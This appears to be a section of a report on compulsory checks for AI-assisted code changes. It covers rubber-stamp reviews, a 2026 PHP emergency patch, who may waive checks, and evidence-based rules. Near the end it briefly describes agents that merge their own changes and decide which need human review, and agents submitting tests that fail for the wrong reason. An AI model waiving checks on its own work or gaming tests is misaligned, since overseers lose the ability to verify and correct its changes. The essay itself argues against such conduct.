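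Projects can change their rules quickly. In *coding-assistants*, Brauner (2026) removed the kernel's requirement that contributors name the model they used, arguing that it gave companies free advertising and added little or no useful information. The change affected eight lines of one file.

Another objection is that people stop doing compulsory steps carefully. As output grew at the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled. If reviewers approve changes without reading them, *d* falls to nearly zero, but the step still takes time. Such a review can be worse than none, because other people may trust the approval.

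This objection applies mainly to checks that depend on human attention. CI runs a reproduction test the same way on every change. If human reviewers miss most of the faults planted in a trial, requiring review for fewer changes will probably help more than adding another approval.

LLVM requires contributors to answer questions, which is harder to treat as a formality than ticking a box. However, a contributor can still paste the questions into a model and send back its answers, although LLVM's policy specifically discourages this.

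### Security fixes that can't wait

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two flaws. Either could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days earlier. A compulsory check that delays a fix like this gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw.

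But checks weren't the main cause of the delay. According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？*, a Japanese account of what went wrong, a PHP developer noticed signs of one flaw in 2024. Nobody then knew how to attack it, and the possible repairs risked breaking existing programs. The security team couldn't reach a consensus on a repair. The PHP Foundation, which funds the language's development, called this a structural failure and is changing its procedures to allow majority votes.

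On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif and OpenAI independently reported that attackers could exploit the problem, and repairing it became the top priority. The developers planned to release the fix on 22 October. They released it a day early after details leaked, as Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline* also reports. The emergency therefore shortened a 72-day process by one day, and the developers had ten weeks to reproduce the flaws and test the repair.

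Organisations that ran PHP had much less time. They could install the new version at once or stay exposed while they tested it. Many took their sites offline instead. The Straits Times' *Governments, companies take websites offline over PHP flaws* lists government sites in Germany, Finland and the Czech Republic among them. Cloudflare updated its firewall rules as a stopgap, according to The Business Times' *Government websites in Europe go dark as software flaw sparks security scramble*. Japan's computer emergency centre warned that such measures block only particular routes of attack, and told organisations to update promptly after adequate testing.

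The cost model helps estimate how much testing is adequate. In another invented example, an online shop has a 2% chance per day of a break-in that would cost $500,000. Staying exposed costs $10,000 a day on average, or about $420 an hour. The patch has a 5% chance of breaking the shop's own software, at a cost of $50,000, and an hour of tests would catch 80% of such failures. The tests save $2,000 on average, so they are worth an hour's wait. A three-day review would cost $30,000 in added risk, far more than it could save. If the shop loses $5,000 a day by closing, it should close while the tests run.

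**Harm from patching.** Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told organisations to patch PHP immediately or disconnect their systems. On 17 November, one of the NSA's own internal networks went down. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the PHP patching and said some systems did "not come back up" as expected, according to the Los Angeles Times. The NSA said only that the outage occurred during scheduled routine maintenance.

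Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration also had outages around that time. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked, so it would be wrong to blame them all on hurried patching. The NSA's outage came nearly four weeks after the PHP release, and nobody has said whether the agency skipped any tests. The NSA's case is evidence that patching can cause an outage, but only weak evidence that haste caused this one.

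The October fix was also incomplete. PeRu's *PHP opravuje sedm kritických chyb, phpAfterShell obchází říjnovou záplatu* reports that attackers could bypass it through a new flaw, which PHP's developers fixed in November. According to TecAdmin's *PHP Security Advisory Nov 2026* (2026), what is probably the same flaw affected only one version of PHP, under a narrow set of configurations. More tests in October might have found it, but one more day probably wouldn't have made much difference.

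About three weeks after the release, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Some experts concluded that people had overestimated the threat. They may be right, although the number of break-ins may be low partly because so many organisations patched quickly or went offline.

A project can prepare for emergencies by choosing a shorter list of checks in advance. For a security fix, the list might include a reproduction showing that the attack no longer works, the fast tests, and one other person's review of the diff. Slower tests and a fuller review could follow within a few days after the change lands. Google runs its slow tests after landing even for ordinary changes.

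### Who may waive a check

Someone has to be able to waive a check, because a rule without exceptions will eventually block something urgent. That person shouldn't be the change's author and should share responsibility for any damage the change causes. For a payment system, this might be the engineer in charge of payments, but not the manager waiting for the new feature.

LLVM maintainers decide whether a particular contribution is worth reviewing, but standing exceptions to the project's rule on human involvement are handled separately. The project council approved the only one, for a bot that maintains some of the project's build files, after a formal proposal.

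Agents shouldn't be able to waive checks on their own work. Lopopolo's agents can merge their own changes and effectively decide which ones need human judgement. This may be acceptable for an internal beta, but for a payment system it would be safer to base that decision on something outside the agent's control, such as which files the change touches.

A waiver should name the check, the reason for skipping it, the person who approved the waiver and a date by which somebody will run the check. Otherwise people can easily postpone a test and never run it. The approver is responsible for the decision to skip the check, even if someone else introduced the fault.

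Teams should also count waivers. At Cloudflare, people override the AI reviewer on 0.6% of changes. If a team waives a check on a third of its changes, it should find out whether the check is too broad or people are avoiding it.

### Requiring a procedure or requiring evidence

A rule can require an agent to follow a procedure, such as writing a failing test before it edits the code. It can instead require evidence that the bug is fixed, such as a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code.

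The kernel's rules prescribe steps, from reading the documentation to verifying the fix, and also require an assistant to admit what it couldn't build, test or reproduce. A reproducer or such an admission saves a maintainer time even if the maintainer doesn't know the order in which the agent worked.

Most of the arguments for compulsory checks support requiring evidence rather than a particular procedure. In the cost model, the savings come from catching faults, regardless of when the agent wrote the test. Google's experiment found almost no difference between writing the test first and last. CI can also run a test on both versions of the code, whereas a reviewer who wants to know whether an agent followed a procedure has to read its logs or trust its report.

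Requirements for evidence should also last longer than rules about how to work as agents improve. A better agent may work in a better way than the rules prescribe, but its users still need the fault fixed. Requirements for evidence also leave room for evidence that nobody thought to require. For example, LLVM's policy praises a pull request that included a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler's optimisations preserve a program's behaviour.

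A procedure is still necessary when the result doesn't show what maintainers need to know. For example, models write better tests when they haven't seen the code, but a maintainer can't tell from a finished test whether the model had seen it. Maintainers therefore have to control how agents write the tests, perhaps by running that session themselves. StrongDM's scenarios similarly lose much of their value if agents can read them while writing the code.

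Zig's argument for developing contributors also supports a procedure. A newcomer learns by working on a change, so an identical change from a model wouldn't help a newcomer develop, even with strong evidence that it was correct.

Some faults are too intermittent for a reliable failing test. A rule for these faults could accept error rates from before and after the fix, or a report from a race detector, and let a maintainer decide whether that evidence is enough. A rule that accepted only failing tests would block some good repairs and encourage agents to submit tests that fail for the wrong reason.
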